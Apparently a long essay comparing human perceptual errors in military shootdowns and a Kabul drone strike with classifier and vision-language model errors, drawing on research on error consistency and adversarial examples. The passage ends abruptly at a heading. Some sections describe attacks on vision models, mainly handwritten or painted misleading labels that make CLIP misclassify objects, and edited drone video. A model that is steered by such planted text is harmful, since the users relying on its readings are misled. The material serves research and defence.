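After that, the crew could reconcile almost everything the airliner did with the label. It did not answer radio warnings, probably because its pilot was busy with the climb and not listening to the emergency frequency. The ship detected no radar signals from it, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. It was three or four miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide air corridor, and the captain had seen other airliners keep to the centre. But one officer jumped up and told the captain that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement.

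The second misread cue was the aircraft's altitude. The captain received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who relayed information to the officers over the ship's internal circuit, began to report that the aircraft was descending. The recordings show it climbing from 11,230 feet at 16 miles to 12,950 feet at 10 miles. The captain's air defence adviser was directly in front of a console that would have shown the climb, but passed on the reports without checking it. Between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, the captain decided to fire.

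Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist and drew on their idea of "scenario fulfillment". On this account, the coordinator was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 and unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. But some of the distortion may have come later. One supervisor remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet just before the missiles hit, but the recordings show it was at that height 33 seconds afterwards, as it fell towards the sea.

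The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. If Crowe was right, the captain was in much the same position as the crew in the Bayes example, and even a correct report of a climb might not have stopped him from firing.

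### How much was the fault of the displays?

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that the design of the ship's Aegis combat system had made the crew likely to fail. Its consoles showed altitude as a number but not whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to work that out in the middle of a battle by comparing readings taken at different moments. The large screens that the captain relied on could not show current altitude. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the developer RCA and a veteran of similar systems in the Vietnam War, had pushed unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. He recalls that the Navy commented on the software specification in a single meeting of a few hours.

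Ding also discusses a possible mix-up over track numbers, the labels the system gives to aircraft. The airliner was at first track 4474. Aegis may then have automatically switched it to 4131, a number the nearby frigate Sides had assigned, and 4474 passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked for the altitude of 4474 would then have been given the altitude of an aircraft that really was descending. Fogarty's timeline gives this some support. About two minutes before the missiles were launched, an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, but it had actually been about 380.

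These points weaken the case for scenario fulfilment. Fogarty also raises the possibility that the coordinator read out the range and others took it for the altitude, or that he confused the two on the console. The range of an approaching aircraft always falls, so either mistake would make the aircraft seem to descend, whatever the crew expected. Ding goes further and says that later studies undermined the psychological account and supported an explanation based on information overload and awkward displays.

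A poor display helps explain how the false altitude arose, but it is a weaker explanation for why nobody corrected it. The true altitude was available on the consoles, and the air-defence adviser admitted having "no reason to doubt" the people who reported otherwise. The adviser had concluded early on that the aircraft was an F-14, so a report that it was diving was unsurprising, and there were only seconds to question it.

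The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Two of its members judged it to be an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims, and its captain decided that it was no threat. Belief may explain why the two crews judged the aircraft differently, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of belief from that of the display or stress, because the Sides had different equipment, it was not in the gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading towards it.

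Most likely, the equipment made false readings easy to produce and the crew's belief made them easy to accept. The error is still humanlike, because a competent person with the same console and the same few minutes might well have made it too, and anyone can understand it afterwards. So the rate of humanlike errors depends partly on how engineers present the evidence.

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

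On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The pilots had mistaken them for Hinds, Soviet-built attack helicopters that Iraq flew, according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. All 26 people aboard the helicopters died, including British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the congressional audit office GAO, found that the official Air Force inquiry had concentrated on failures of command and control.

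Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational psychologist, reconstructs the pilots' reasoning in *Friendly Fire* (2000). They expected to be the first friendly aircraft in the no-fly zone that morning. When the lead pilot reported a radar contact, a controller in the surveillance aircraft overseeing the flight replied that the screen showed nothing there. The pilots then challenged the contact electronically and got no lasting friendly reply, partly because the helicopters were using a code meant for flights outside the zone. Together, these events left the pilots unable to think of a friendly aircraft that the contact could be, although none of them was direct evidence that it was Iraqi.

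The pilots were supposed to identify the two dark green helicopters by sight, but they saw them in a valley for only a few seconds, from fighters flying at about 500 miles an hour. Neither pilot noticed the American flags on the Black Hawks. The lead pilot misread the helicopters' short wings, which held extra fuel tanks and, from above and behind, resembled the wings on which a Hind carries its weapons.

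The second pilot then flew past and radioed "tally two", which the lead pilot took as confirmation that the helicopters were Hinds. The second pilot later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot had treated a single identification as two, much as a captain might count one altitude report four times. The helicopters were also harder to recognise than the altitude on the Vincennes was to read, because no console displayed the right answer. The pilots had only a quick look at an unfamiliar shape, so their expectations had far more influence on what they saw.

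### Eight hours over Kabul

Haste may explain both of these shootdowns, which happened within minutes, but the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 came after observers had followed a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours. The missile destroyed the car and killed three men and seven children. Neither the car nor its driver posed any threat. In a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, stressed that the strike had not been rushed.

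Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks by ISIS-K, the local branch of Islamic State. Many mentioned a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. As many as six drones were watching a compound that the Americans linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer for a California-based aid group.

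Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, draws on 66 pages of the military's first inquiry, which *The New York Times* obtained through a lawsuit. They show how the analysts interpreted one ordinary event after another:

| What the observers saw | What they concluded | The innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The car stopped at a suspect compound | The driver was meeting ISIS-K | Ahmadi was collecting a laptop from the home of a superior |
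| Men loaded the car carefully | The load was explosives | They were loading containers of water |
| The car took an "erratic route" | The driver was avoiding cameras | Ahmadi was driving colleagues to and from work |
| Someone shut a gate behind the car and someone ran in the courtyard | They were part of the plot | Ahmadi had come home to his family |
| A large fireball followed the missile | The car had held explosives | A propane tank behind the car had probably caught fire |

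Here the analysts mostly saw the events accurately but overestimated how much each one proved. Bombers load cars carefully, but so do people with heavy cans of water, so careful loading is very weak evidence for either. By Bayes' rule, a cue that is equally common under both explanations should leave the odds unchanged.

Small mistakes of this kind add up over a long day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts start out 20% sure that a car is a threat and then see ten events that are equally likely whether or not it is one. If they treat each event as favouring "threat" by only 1.5:1, the odds rise from 1:4 to about 14:1, and the analysts end up 94% sure without having learned anything. Eight hours of watching could make a strike team more confident in the same way. Extra time helps only if the observers are prepared to count some of what they see as neutral or as evidence against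 the threat.

The belief was also close to the truth, which made it harder to doubt. The next day, attackers did launch rockets at the airport from a white Toyota, about 200 metres from the compound where Ahmadi had first stopped. The intelligence about the plot was partly right, but the Americans had followed the wrong car. Shortly before the strike, new intelligence suggested that the attack would not come until the following day. One person told investigators that the team was worried about losing the target.

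The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of a second inquiry, attributes the deaths to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret or remember evidence in a way that supports an existing belief. The full report is classified, so outsiders cannot judge how much each contributed. Communication clearly failed at least once. Khan reports that a CIA drone also following the car observed children, possibly inside it, moments before the missile hit, and the military's first inquiry does not mention this.

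### Failing to see what is in view

People in combat also make mistakes that don't come from a false story. The coordinator on the Vincennes may have confused range with altitude, a slip that people also make in ordinary office work. Several of the ship's operators also misremembered the airliner's civilian code as 6675 instead of 6760, although the wrong number would not have made it look more like a fighter.

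More strangely, people can also miss something in plain view. The military's own video showed a child in the Kabul compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody watching at the time noticed, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. The strike team's belief that the courtyard was clear of civilians may have contributed. The poor view may have contributed too, since McKenzie described the figures in the footage as partly hidden and only briefly visible. But people concentrating on one task often miss other things even when they have a clear view, an effect psychologists call *inattentional blindness*.

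In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) tested this on experts. They asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set of scans. Twenty of the 24 did not report it. An eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

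The radiologists were looking for small, pale, round things, and a large dark figure was irrelevant to that search. No warning or briefing had given them a false belief about gorillas. A drone operator concentrating on a car could miss a child in the same way, even without firmly believing that the courtyard is empty. This error differs from a context-driven one, and correcting the operator's beliefs about the car would not necessarily prevent it.

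Missing the gorilla is a humanlike error, because most of the experts given the same scans and task missed it. To someone who already knows where the gorilla is, the error seems as absurd as calling a turtle a rifle.

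## Do people and classifiers fail on the same images?

Researchers can test how alien a classifier's errors are by showing people the same images and counting how many of those errors people also make.

### Counting shared errors

Suppose that two observers each label 100 images and each gets 80 right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They will therefore be right together or wrong together on 68% of the images by chance alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, took a statistic that social scientists use to compare questionnaire answers and used it to correct for this. Their *error consistency* is

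κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Here *c*_obs is the share of images on which the two observers are both right or both wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected by chance. For observers with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, *c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). If the two observers in the example agree on 76% of the images, κ = (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. They are then both wrong on eight images, compared with the four expected by chance.

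Equal accuracy does not determine κ. The same two observers, each scoring 80%, could make all 20 of their errors on the same images, which gives κ = 1, and neither could correct the other. If they shared no errors, κ would be −0.25, and at least one of them would be right about each image.

The measure considers only which images observers get wrong, so it treats two observers as agreeing if one calls a husky a wolf and the other calls it a sofa. It also cannot reach 1 when the observers' accuracies differ. If one observer gets 80% of the images right and the other gets 20% right, then one must be right and the other wrong on at least 60% of them, so their κ cannot exceed about 0.12.

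### Networks share errors with other networks

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 networks trained on ImageNet. They needed pictures that cause plenty of errors, so they used line drawings, black silhouettes, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, like the cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then picked one of 16 classes, such as car, dog or chair. These were the average values of κ on the 1,280 pictures with mixed shape and texture:

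| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard later network | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S made errors on almost the same images as ResNet-50, and its errors were no closer to people's than AlexNet's were. This was surprising because CORnet-S has loops like those in the visual cortex and led a ranking of how well networks predict the activity of neurons in primates. The highest value for any two networks, 0.793, came from the line drawings, for two networks with different wiring, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. On all three kinds of picture, networks shared more errors with one another than people shared with one another.

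The gap between people and networks is less clear than it looks in the table, because part of the low overlap in errors comes from the networks' very low accuracy on these pictures. On the mixed pictures, people named the object whose shape they saw between 62% and 86% of the time, but ResNet-50 did so only 18% of the time. If κ was calculated with the same rule for a right answer, its maximum for ResNet-50 and an average person is about 0.12, and the observed 0.068 is more than half of that. On the silhouettes, networks came closer to people's accuracy and also shared more errors with people.

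It probably doesn't explain everything. Geirhos and colleagues also tested people and networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Both were about 96% accurate, and their errors differed as much as before. But only two people took that test, and at 96% accuracy there are few errors to compare.

Relying on shape seems to make a network's errors more like people's. In a comparison on the mixed pictures, a network that mostly followed texture, with a shape bias of 20.5%, had a κ of 0.066 with people, while a network whose training had raised its shape bias to 81.4% had a κ of 0.195. Some of this increase may again come from accuracy, since a network that follows shape gets more of these pictures right.

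People rely on shape from an early age. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, showed distorted pictures to 146 children aged 4 to 15, who answered by pointing at one of 16 icons. Even the four- to six-year-olds did better than networks trained on ImageNet, and the researchers estimate that children need relatively little visual experience to reach this level. Networks trained on far larger collections have since caught up with people on distorted pictures, but Huber and colleagues conclude that these networks seem to use different strategies, which need more data.

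### More accurate than people, but wrong elsewhere

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, avoided the problem of weak networks by studying classifiers that were more accurate than the people they were compared with. They took 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 that already had three human labels each. They trained 13 classifiers, each with a different method for coping with wrong labels, on 40,000 of the photographs and tested them on the other 10,000. The human labels were right 81.9% to 82.8% of the time and the classifiers 84.5% to 90.0%.

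These classifiers mostly did not pick up people's mistakes, even though they had learned from people's labels, mistakes included. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of observers on sets of images chosen so that half the answers were right and half were wrong. By their formula, two unrelated observers would match 50% of the time. Two classifiers matched 59% to 100% of the time, but a classifier and a person matched only 46% to 49% of the time. Training the classifiers on different annotators' labels or using different network designs did not change the pattern.

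Another of their results makes it possible to calculate κ. One classifier was right on 84.96% of the images and one set of human labels on 81.88%. At least one of the two was right on 95.82%, so both were wrong on 4.18%, compared with 2.7% expected by chance, which gives a κ of about 0.10. Liu and colleagues also looked for a second classifier to make up for the first one's errors. The best they found was 89.95% accurate, but both classifiers were wrong on 7.66% of the images, compared with 1.5% expected by chance, for a κ of about 0.56. The human labels were right on 72% of the images that the first classifier got wrong. The second classifier was right on only 49% of them, though it was more accurate overall than the human labels.

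The overlap between people's and classifiers' errors is slightly above chance on one measure and slightly below it on the other, but on both it is far lower than the overlap between two classifiers. The human labels are a weak standard, though. An error rate of 18% on ten everyday classes suggests that some annotators were hurried or careless, and careless mistakes can occur on any image. Liu and colleagues found that even two annotators only sometimes made the same mistake. Some of the low overlap may therefore come from noise in the human answers rather than from how the classifiers process images.

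Their most informative test ranked the images by difficulty in several ways. When they used a classifier's confidence, the classifiers' accuracy rose steeply along the ranking (slope 1.00), while people's hardly changed (slope 0.11). Ranking images by how many classifiers got them right gave nearly the same result. But when they ranked images by how long people took to label them, or by how much people disagreed, both people and classifiers did worse on the harder ones. So images that are hard for people tend to be hard for classifiers too, but classifiers also fail on some images that people find easy, and alien errors would be among those failures.

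### Comparing errors at the same level of difficulty

Researchers often make pictures harder to recognize by blurring them, adding grain or lowering the contrast. It isn't obvious how much blur makes a picture as hard as a given amount of grain does, and a comparison that mixes easy and hard pictures can mislead. Xu and colleagues therefore built a scale of difficulty from human performance. They used an existing collection of distorted photographs in 16 classes, with answers from four people for each kind and strength of distortion.

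Their score converts each accuracy *a* into *l* = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The score is the average *l* for the distorted pictures minus the average for undistorted ones, divided by the standard deviation for undistorted ones. On undistorted pictures, *l* averaged 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers human accuracy to 70% has an *l* of 0.85 and scores (0.85 − 2.14)/0.28 = −4.6.

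The scores fell into four levels of difficulty. At the *reference* level, the easiest, people recognise the pictures about as well as undistorted ones. At the *near* level they make noticeably more errors, at the *far* level many more, and at the *extreme* level they are guessing. Xu and colleagues left the extreme level out of their comparison of people with models, because comparing two observers who are both guessing shows nothing about how they see.

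They also measured whether observers give the same wrong answer, which κ does not measure. *Misclassification agreement* is calculated only from images that both observers get wrong, and it corrects for chance in the same way as κ. Suppose two observers are both wrong on 50 images and choose the same wrong label for 20 of them, or 40%. If they would match on 10% by chance, their misclassification agreement is (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.33.

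The study compared 31 models of three types. *Convolutional networks*, such as ResNet-50, pass small filters across the image. *Vision transformers* cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Xu and colleagues call the third type *vision-language models*, and they include CLIP, which matches images to descriptions, and BLIP, which also learned from captioned images. The term usually means a model that takes images and text together and answers in text. None of the 31 was a chat model of the kind people now use.

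For each model, Xu and colleagues averaged the two measures and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. A score of 1 means that a model's errors resemble a person's as closely as another person's do. At the near level, vision-language models and convolutional networks scored higher than vision transformers. At the far level, vision-language models and vision transformers scored higher than convolutional networks. No model scored close to 1 at either level.

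A model's ranking at one level was therefore a poor guide to its ranking at the other. Convolutional networks' κ with people fell almost to zero on heavily blurred and very grainy pictures, possibly because these networks depend on fine texture, which blur removes, while people can still use the coarse shape. Accuracy was also a poor guide to how humanlike a model's errors were. Vision transformers were generally more accurate than convolutional networks on undistorted pictures, yet their errors at the near level were less humanlike. Training may explain some of these differences, since the models learned from different sets of images.

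People and models sometimes failed on the same pictures without choosing the same wrong labels, and sometimes chose the same wrong labels despite less overlap in which pictures they failed on. On mildly distorted pictures, several models' misclassification agreement with people was close to that between people, but their κ with people was lower than that between people. When such a model and a person both failed, they often chose the same wrong label, but the model also failed on pictures that the person got right. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion can create a "false lead", a resemblance to one particular wrong class that misleads both people and models. At very low contrast, people and models largely failed on the same pictures but gave different wrong answers.

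These results may apply to military systems, because drone and satellite images suffer from blur, grain and low contrast, but none of the studies used military images. The results suggest that a plausible wrong label from a classifier is weak evidence that a person would have made the same mistake.

### Can the same alteration fool both?

Adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause a chosen mistake, offer a stricter test than these comparisons, whose images were not altered in that way. If networks respond to patterns that people cannot use, an alteration designed to fool a network should affect people no more than random noise of the same strength.

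Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this on 38 people. No one can calculate a gradient for a human brain, so they relied on transfer. They gave each of ten networks a first step that blurred the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of view, then computed alterations that misled all ten at once. The perturbation size was 32 brightness steps out of 255, four times the size in the tank example and large enough to see on the screen. Participants saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flickering random patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage.

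For comparison, Elsayed and colleagues flipped some of the alterations upside down before adding them to the pictures. A flipped alteration is just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture beneath it. On two networks that weren't used to make the alterations, the originals worked 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers. People also made more errors with the original alterations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment and puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points.

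Elsayed and colleagues also tested whether the alterations pushed people towards a particular answer or just spoiled the picture. They asked people to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they showed an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and asked whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the class the attacker intended more than half the time, so the alterations had pushed them towards it. The effect was clear when people responded quickly and too small to detect when they responded slowly.

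The researchers removed pictures with large green lawns from this experiment because nearly all of them showed dogs, and participants could have learned to answer "dog" whenever they saw grass. People who only glimpse a picture can evidently use its background much as the wolf classifier used snow.

With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest two explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. The brain has many connections that carry signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, and given time, these may correct the first impression. Alternatively, people may be as vulnerable as networks, but to alterations that nobody can find by attacking networks that lack such connections.

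Some of the effect remained when people had unlimited time. In a follow-up by Veerabadran and colleagues using pictures of cats and dogs, people were wrong on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of those with flipped alterations. At 32 steps, an alteration may partly hide details that people need, such as the shape of an ear, which could explain some of the errors in the original experiment as well.

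### A slight preference or a changed judgement?

Veerabadran and colleagues then used smaller alterations, of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The study did this in three ways, with nearly 400 people in each experiment:

| People taking part | The two versions | Average preference for the version the networks favoured |
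|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat altered to look more like a cat to networks, and the same cat altered to look less like one | 3 to 5 points above 50% |
| 396 | A picture of something else altered towards "cat", and the same picture with the alteration mirrored | 5 to 7 points above 50% |
| 389 | A picture of something else altered towards "cat", and the same picture altered towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points above 50% |

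Cats and trucks are examples here of several classes. The third experiment is the most convincing because the same pair of pictures appeared with both questions, and people's choices shifted with the question. A general dislike of the more distorted picture could not explain that shift. The preference grew with the size of the alteration, but the researchers could detect it even when the alteration was two steps, a change almost nobody would notice.

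Networks reacted far more strongly than people did. At two steps in the third experiment, people chose the version altered towards the named class 52% of the time, while a network that the researchers had not used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. People would reach 52% if the alteration determined their choice in 4 trials out of 100 and they guessed in the other 96. On the same assumption, the alteration determined the network's choice in about 71 trials out of 100. Inattention may explain some of the human guessing.

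This effect falls far short of fooling people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture of an omelette gives a person 10 units of evidence for "omelette" over "cat", and that an alteration towards "cat" removes 0.1. Someone who sees the altered picture alone still has 9.9 units in favour of "omelette" and gives the right answer every time. But when people see two versions side by side and choose which looks more like a cat, the evidence for "omelette" is nearly the same in both and cancels out. Only the difference of 0.1 can guide the choice, so even a very weak influence can show up over thousands of trials. To fool a person the way an attack fools a network, the alteration would have to change the person's answer for a single picture, which would require removing more than 10 units.

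Veerabadran and colleagues checked this directly by asking people to classify single altered pictures. Even at 16 steps, people made few errors. The experiments therefore show that people are slightly sensitive to patterns that can completely mislead a network, but not that they make the network's errors. The network's response to a particular pair also only weakly predicted people's preference for it, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29.

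The finding still matters for explaining alien errors because it suggests that people perceive some of the patterns networks use but give them very little weight. Ilyas and colleagues had argued that networks use real patterns that people cannot perceive. How much weight people give a pattern seems to depend partly on shape. When people had to choose between alterations made with convolutional networks and with vision transformers, they more often judged the transformers' version closer to the target class. Those alterations followed object edges more closely, and the transformers themselves relied somewhat more on shape.

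### When the attack changes the object

Training a network on adversarial examples makes it harder to mislead with faint, static-like changes. An attacker held to the same limit must then find other changes, some of which also affect people. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8 steps out of 255, a record at the time. They collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that the network got wrong under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify them.

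The three people got about 64% of the altered images right on average, and each did much worse than on the original versions. GPT-4 got 44% right. If people classified the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately estimated, from how robustness improves with larger networks and more data, that networks' accuracy would level off at about 90%. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests that any observer would misclassify a similar share of the altered images.

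The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four observers labelled it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid, meaning they no longer recognisably showed the object named by their label. Most of these were ambiguous and showed nothing clear. The other 39% (roughly 280 images) were "deceptive": the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, often because the picture now plainly showed something else.

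Even so, nearly three-quarters of the images that the network misclassified were valid. With the invalid images removed, the network's robust accuracy rose only to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. Adversarial training had made some of its errors match people's, but people could still avoid most of the network's errors. The human figures are rough because they come from three people on the research team. CIFAR-10 pictures are also so small that altering a few pixels can remove an ear or a leg. It is not known how often this happens in larger images.

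Whether a deceptive image causes an error depends on the question. An observer who names the new object may be right about what the picture shows, in which case the original label is out of date. But if the question is what was in front of the camera, the person and the network are both wrong. A commander watching drone video wants to know what is in the scene, so an enemy who could edit the video this way would cause an error that the classifier and the analyst share.

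## Do newer models also fall for plausible but false context?

A vision-language model takes in words along with the picture, so it could in principle make the same context-driven errors as the crew of the Vincennes. A radio warning cannot mislead a classifier that learned only from labelled photographs, because such a classifier takes in no words.

Most of these models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, much as a classifier does before its last step. An adapter converts those lists into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then uses them and the user's question to produce an answer. It has learned from its training text that dogs have four legs and tanks have tracks, which helps when a picture is unclear. But this also lets it answer "How many legs does this dog have?" while hardly using the picture, and nobody would notice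 on ordinary photographs.

### A dog with five legs

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) showed this by altering pictures of familiar things. The researchers gave 91 animals an extra leg, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and removed pieces from chessboards set up for the start of a game, among other changes. They then asked five leading models of the time to count the legs, stripes or pieces. The models answered every question about the original pictures correctly, but averaged 17% accuracy across seven kinds of altered picture and 2% on the animals. Three-quarters of their answers were the ones that general knowledge or the surrounding pattern would suggest.

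People also miss things in plain view, but usually while they are looking for something else. The radiologists who missed the gorilla were searching for nodules, and would presumably have found it if asked directly. The models were asked directly about the altered detail and had no time limit. When Vo and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a five-legged animal had four legs, the models were right only 25% of the time. Telling them to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the picture raised their counting accuracy by about two percentage points.

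The picture itself can also create a misleading expectation. In one test, the number of marks in each cell of a grid followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. When asked about that cell, the models were right 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers matched the surrounding pattern. The researchers had invented these grids, so the models could not have memorised them. A model might similarly mistake a lone ambulance in a column of armoured vehicles for another armoured vehicle, though drone video is very different from a grid of marks.

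To find out where the models lose the information, Vo and colleagues examined a small model, LLaVA-OneVision. They trained a simple linear classifier on the output of its image encoder, and this classifier could tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones 95% of the time. The full model scored 50%, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The encoder's output contained information about the extra leg, but this had almost no effect on the answer. Expectation is probably not the whole explanation, because the linear classifier was trained on thousands of examples of this distinction, and the full model was right only about 66% of the time even at telling four plain rectangles from five.

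Relying on expectation is sometimes reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that a dog has four legs, and a glimpse of the picture favours five legs by 20 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the observer should still favour four by 500 to 1. But a person can look again and count the legs, which soon provides much stronger evidence than the first glimpse. The models mostly failed to get this evidence from a clear picture, or to use it.

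### Do the models of 2026 still do this?

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, ran a similar test with newer models and a fuller comparison with people. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differed in a single count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, they gave the usual number. People who saw each picture for a few seconds scored 98.9% and 97.5%. (The human scores come from majority votes among 25 people, which hide individual slips.)

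The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with extra parts. If this carries over to military equipment, a model might report missiles on an empty launcher because launchers usually carry them.

Alzahrani and colleagues also tried to weaken the expectation. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models were probably recognising the parrot in the picture and giving the usual number for parrots. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, even though it removed information. Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts also raised it by 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points.

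Models released in 2026 still make this error. It is less clear how often the best of them do, because the main test had reasoning switched off and did not include the strongest models of late 2026. The evidence on model size is mixed. Vo and colleagues found that larger open models gave the expected answer more often than smaller ones, while Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite in most of the model families they tested.

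The subject of the picture matters a great deal, as *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) shows for GPT-5:

| Subject | Right on original pictures | Right on altered pictures | Gave the expected answer on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something is present | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.5% |
| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% |
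| Medicine | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% |

GPT-5 did very poorly at counting in altered pictures, but with industrial pictures it did better on the altered versions than on the originals. A model's average score across animals, logos and flags is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle military vehicles.

In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) suggest why a model might ignore what its own image encoder has detected. They argue that image encoders and language models organise the world differently, so no simple adapter can translate fully between them. In one experiment, they trained a model on pictures paired with text but left out several concepts that its encoder and language model had each already learned. The model named those concepts in 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% when trained on the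 full data. Without the missing data, it described a pizza, for example, as a large round pie with a crust.

Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 models with different encoders. Models whose two halves matched better tended to do better on Vo and colleagues' altered pictures. Gideoni and colleagues expect the mismatch to persist in larger models because pictures and captions contain different information. But they have not shown that a better match would remove the errors.

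### When the label overrides the object

Written words in a scene can mislead a model more directly. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, Gabriel Goh and colleagues first showed this with CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. When they stuck a handwritten label on an object, CLIP classified the object as whatever the label named. Later work traced the effect to parts of CLIP's final layers that pass information from written words into the summary used for classification. *Not What You Asked For* also reports that misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average in a test of 99 vision-language models.

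CLIP probably learned this for the same reason that the wolf classifier learned to use snow. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, so reading those words helps match captions to pictures. People also trust labels, especially on a closed crate, but someone who can see a mug would almost never call it a clock because of a note stuck to its side.

An attacker needs only paint and a brush to exploit this weakness, not access to the network's weights or a carefully computed pattern. Misleading words can also appear by accident. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) tests a defence for CLIP using photographs edited to include neon signs, street signs, billboards and engraved plates with misleading text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also tests a defence for CLIP. CLIP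 thus still has this weakness, but it is unclear how far the strongest chat models of late 2026 share it.

In one related test of 2025 chat models, adding a few words modestly reduced accuracy. Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name above each altered picture, such as "Adidas" above the logo with four stripes. The name was correct, but it strengthened the wrong expectation. Accuracy fell by 4.5 points on average, and by more than 6 points for o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason before they answer.

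### The surgeon riddle

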